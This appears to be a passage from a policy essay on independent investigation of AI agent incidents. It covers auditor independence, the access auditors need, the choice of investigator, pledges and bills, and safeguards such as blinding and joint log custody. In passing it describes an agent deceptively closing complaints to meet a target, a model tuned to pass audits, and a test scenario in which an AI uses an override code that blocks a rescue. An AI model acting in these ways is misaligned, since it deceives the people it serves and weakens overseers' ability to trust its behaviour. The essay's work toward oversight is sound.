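The best evidence that different rules can help comes from India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

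Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to do this. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system than at plants that paid them. The plants in the reformed system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Because the changes were made together, the trial cannot show which mattered most. More scrutiny alone seems to have done little. The team's report for its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, includes a preliminary finding that doubling government inspections, from about two to four a year, did not significantly reduce pollution.

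The Gujarat result applies best to tests that a second team can repeat. Another team with the same model and environment can rerun an agent and compare the counts, but it cannot recheck a claim that training was 60% to blame. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant over a bad report, while nobody has such power over most AI products. Gujarat's old audits were also exceptionally poor, and often sold for less than it cost to take the readings.

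Sponsorship can also influence competent work. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse on standard checks of method and better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

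Cochrane rates the evidence on conclusions as low quality, and companies may simply sponsor the studies most likely to succeed. A newer comparison, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, has the same weakness. It covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

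A developer could pay for a flawless replay of a situation in which its model happens to behave well. A reviewer who checked only the method would miss the problem, so an investigator needs the freedom to choose which questions to test.

### The access each test needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its reasoning, and white-box access adds the weights and internal activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. To diagnose the cause of misconduct, an auditor also needs access to the deployer.

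| Test | Needed from the developer | Needed from the deployer | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the incident | The same model version, settings and safety classifiers | The original inputs, instructions, permissions and a copy of the environment | Either |
| Swap the model | The original model, for comparison | The same environment | The deployer, or the developer if only it can still run the original |
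| Change the targets or instructions | The original model and the developer's own instructions | Every target and instruction, including informal ones | Either |
| Inspect the model's internals | White-box access and tools for using it | The record of what the agent read | Mainly the developer, unless the weights are public |
| Interview staff and read internal documents | Training staff, reward design, reports of similar incidents | Managers, clerks, bonus rules, staff messages | Each firm, for its own part |

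An integrator that wrote the agent's instructions or tools could block most of these too.

Neither firm can run the full set of tests alone. The energy supplier could do much of the testing itself, as long as the developer still sold the same model version. It could rerun its own complaints, try a rival's model and remove the 95% target. But it could not be sure it was testing the same system, since Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute weaker models under heavy load without telling anyone. It also could not examine the weights or the training records.

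The developer could examine both, but without the supplier's help it would have to guess how the complaints system worked.

Evidence from inspecting a model's internals is also the hardest to interpret. An activation pattern that often accompanies deception in tests may have another explanation in a real incident. Investigators should therefore check whether changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour when they replay the incident.

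How much investigators learn from interviews depends on whether staff feel able to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an investigator should have a written promise from the company that it will not punish staff for answering interview questions.

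### Choosing an investigator

| Investigator | Likely access | Interest in the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything about the model, little about the deployer's management | Strong | Outsiders cannot check its work |
| Deployer | Its own targets, staff and systems, with black-box access to the model | Strong | It cannot examine training |
| Hired consultant | Whatever the client supplies | Wants more work from the client | It may lean towards the client |
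| Non-profit evaluator | Usually whatever the developer allows | May need the developer's future cooperation | Few staff, with little experience of deployers' management |
| Government institute | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | No fee at stake, but possible political pressure | National priorities may exclude ordinary incidents |
| Court-appointed expert | Whatever the judge orders | Little, apart from personal beliefs | Available only after somebody sues |

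The two firms still have to do the early work, because they can stop the agent and save the evidence within minutes. Their engineers may also find the right cause. But each should expect the other to repeat its tests before accepting the result.

Consultancies can supply many more people than the non-profits can, but the large ones also earn money by helping companies adopt AI, which gives them a reason to keep developers and deployers happy. Brundage and colleagues recommend strict separation between auditing and consulting, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also warn against auditors depending heavily on one client. Other fields often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. That threshold might be too low for AI because there are so few developers.

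Non-profit evaluators have the most relevant experience, but they are small. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR has about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by models, has about 15 to 20. An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model may also soften its findings, and METR and Redwood acknowledged this pressure in their Hugging Face report. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, but a government that wants a developer to invest in the country may not welcome a damaging report about it.

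A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and make the parties in a civil case share the cost. The expert then has no reason to please one side, but can still be swayed by their own beliefs. Judges seldom appoint such experts, and by the time one does, the developer may have retired the model.

For a dispute worth millions, the best choice is probably a neutral investigator whom both firms appoint by contract soon after the incident and neither can dismiss alone. A non-profit evaluator could do this, with help from people who know how to investigate management. Technicians from both firms could set up the systems, much as the parties do in an NTSB investigation, but should not write the findings. Brundage and colleagues would also bar a company from watching the tests, because it could adjust its model to pass them. That risk is smaller if the investigator has already secured a copy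 of the model.

Cost limits how often anyone will run these tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of one frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit that also covers company practices costs $1 million or more. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. Diagnosing one incident should cost less, because the question is narrower. Even at the price of a basic audit, testing could be worthwhile in the heating case, where $2 million depended on how a court divided the blame, but probably not for a deleted booking database.

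A central fund could pay investigators so that they don't depend on the firms for their pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who they think have strong reasons to want accurate assessments. Insurers do have those reasons when they set premiums, but after a loss, an insurer may be about to reject the claim or sue the developer, which gives it a stake in the investigator's findings.

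### What laws and pledges require

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. Later that month, several large technology companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

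The companies and evaluators have argued over who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information without seeking approval of the whole text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

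OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the promised employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the accord and did not mention the stronger promise.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits of the largest AI companies. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would assess whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

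California legislators have proposed rules for AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would require them to enrol with the state. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. A certificate could therefore help a developer in court even if the certifier had never examined the incident.

In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

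None of these measures, as the companies, legislators and press describe them, requires an outside diagnosis of a particular incident. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rule comes closest, but a developer could still disclose an incident and give its own account of the cause. Embedded evaluators may help if they are already present when something goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since Mowshowitz lists it among the four assessors OpenAI signed in November. But OpenAI's timeline supports the claim. An evaluator inside the company in late May could have asked about the agents' message board six weeks before the attack.

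The measures also do not cover the deployer's incentives. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI may read training records but has no right to see an energy supplier's bonus rules. In a dispute, the evaluator can find faults in the model and the developer's procedures but can only guess at faults in the deployer's. Deployers would have to agree to similar access in their contracts, or a regulator would have to require it.

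### Safeguards and their costs

The firms could agree on the tests before anyone knows the results. For the complaints desk, they might run the original model and a rival's model 300 times each with the 95% target and 300 times each without it. If each run cost $5, the 1,200 runs would cost $6,000, but rebuilding the complaints system could cost far more.

They would also need a rule for telling a wrong aim from confusion. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, includes a test scenario in which an AI can enter an override code that prevents a person's rescue. A second AI grades the act as harmful only if the first understood what the code would do and used it anyway. If the first AI thought the code would send help, the grader records a misunderstanding. The firms could similarly count a closed complaint as deceptive only if the agent's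 record showed that it knew no reply had gone out. But such a rule relies on written reasoning, which may not match the process behind the act.

The developer and deployer should agree on the testing procedure in their sales contract, before either knows which cause it would prefer the tests to find. If they wait until after an incident, logs expire while they negotiate. However, a small deployer may have to accept whatever its supplier drafts, and no contract can anticipate every cause. The investigator should therefore be free to add tests, and should report which ones the firms had not agreed to beforehand.

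Random assignment would stop firms from choosing a friendly investigator, but it needs a central body, a shared fund and a large pool of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would shrink the pool and make each evaluator more dependent on one company. Random assignment could also pick someone with the wrong skills, so the central body would need separate lists for different kinds of incident.

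The Gujarat trial suggests pairing random assignment with surprise rechecks. Suppose an investigator reports no harmful acts in 300 runs, and a second team repeats 60 runs and finds three. After 300 clean runs, the highest plausible rate is about 1%, and at that rate the second team would find three or more only about 2% of the time. One of the teams has probably tested a different system or made a mistake. The recheck adds perhaps a fifth to the cost of the runs, and the developer has to keep the model available for longer.

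Blinding addresses the bias that Murrie's team found. One person would prepare the transcripts and remove the names of the firms and models, and other people would grade them without knowing who had hired the team. This takes extra staff time. A model's style may still reveal its identity, and removing a target from the text may hide the reason for an act. The graders could first judge what the agent knew and did, then see the missing context before judging why it acted.

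AI graders need similar precautions. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 AI incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. This is better than asking a model to read transcripts of its own conduct, as METR and Redwood had to do for much of their work. Two models can still make the same mistake, so people should check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

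Publication rights matter most when the findings embarrass whoever granted access. The investigator should control the conclusions, and each firm should get a short period to correct factual errors and propose redactions. An outsider, such as a retired judge, could settle disagreements over trade secrets. Firms will object that a published diagnosis helps people who want to sue them, and they may refuse to take part. Delaying publication until related lawsuits end would partly address that objection, but other customers might keep using a dangerous agent in the meantime. The investigator should therefore publish any safety warning at once, even if the findings on who was to blame have to wait.

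Joint custody of the logs would stop either firm from quietly deleting or changing them. Both firms could send encrypted copies to a neutral custodian as the agent works. The developer, the deployer and the custodian would each hold a key, and any two keys would open the files, so neither firm could open them alone or block an inquiry by refusing. Existing rules give little guidance on this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments for their rules on stopping AI systems and found that none fully specified what evidence to preserve after a stop.

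The objection to joint custody is privacy. The custodian would hold complaints, medical details or staff messages from many companies, which would attract hackers. Deployers that pay developers not to store their data may not want a third party to store it either. The firms could limit custody to records from agents that can delete data, move money or affect someone's safety, and have the custodian erase the files after the deadline for legal claims.
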